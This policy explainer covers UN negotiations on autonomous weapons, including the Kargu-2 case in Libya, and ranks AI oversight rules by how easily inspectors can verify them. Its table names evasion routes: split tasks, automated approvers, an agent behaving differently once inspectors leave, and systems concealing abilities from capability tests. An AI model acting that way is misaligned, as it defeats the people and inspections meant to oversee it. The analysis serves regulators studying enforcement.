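Countries have negotiated over autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. In 2013, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to begin expert discussions. A formal group of government experts followed and was still debating draft text and definitions in 2025. The New Agenda for Peace, a separate UN policy paper from 2023, called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reported that the main goals were still unmet by the summer of 2026, partly because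 governments disagree about what such weapons are. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a text that nearly all the others support.

A treaty would still be very hard to verify. Satellite images can reveal missile silos, but not whether a drone waits for an operator's permission. An army could pass an inspection and then install different software. Even after an attack, it may remain disputed whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had operated fully autonomously, but its manufacturer denied it.

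### Which rules are easiest to check?

A rule is easiest to check when an outsider holds the evidence. It is hardest to check when compliance depends on secret orders or on what a system might do later. On that basis, the main rules and proposals rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest:

| Rule | What an inspector can check | What the inspector may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission limit | Whether the bank or another outside system blocks a forbidden action | Other routes to the same result |
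| 2. Minimum staffing or maximum caseload | Payroll and the number of approvals | Whether the staff pay attention |
| 3. Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Dates and computing records at a few known companies | Use of the model under another name |
| 4. Human approval of listed actions | Logs, approval times and responses to planted errors | Split tasks and automated approvers |
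| 5. Duty to make oversight possible | Displays, instructions and the stop button | Whether anyone uses them well |
| 6. Ban on fully autonomous agents | How the agent operates during the visit | How it operates afterwards |
| 7. Ban on capable long-term planners | Results of capability tests | Abilities that the system conceals |
| 8. States' promises of human control over weapons | Public statements and official policies | Software and orders in the field |

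The waiting period ranks above ordinary approval rules because it would apply to so few companies that evaluators could work inside each one. Without those evaluators, it would rank several places lower, because an outsider could not easily tell which model a company's researchers were using.

The ban on long-term planners could rise to about third in the ranking if the law defined them by the computing power used in training, because large data centres are hard to hide. But Osogami's objection would then apply, since training computation is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Regulators face the same trade-off with full autonomy. An inspector can check in a minute whether an agent has a physical approval key, but a ban on agents without one would still permit an agent whose overseer presses the key without looking.

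The two rules that are easiest to check, permission limits and staffing minimums, help against different dangers. Permission limits can keep a misaligned system away from money and infrastructure, while a staffing minimum keeps people employed. The tax office already has most of the records needed to enforce a staffing minimum.
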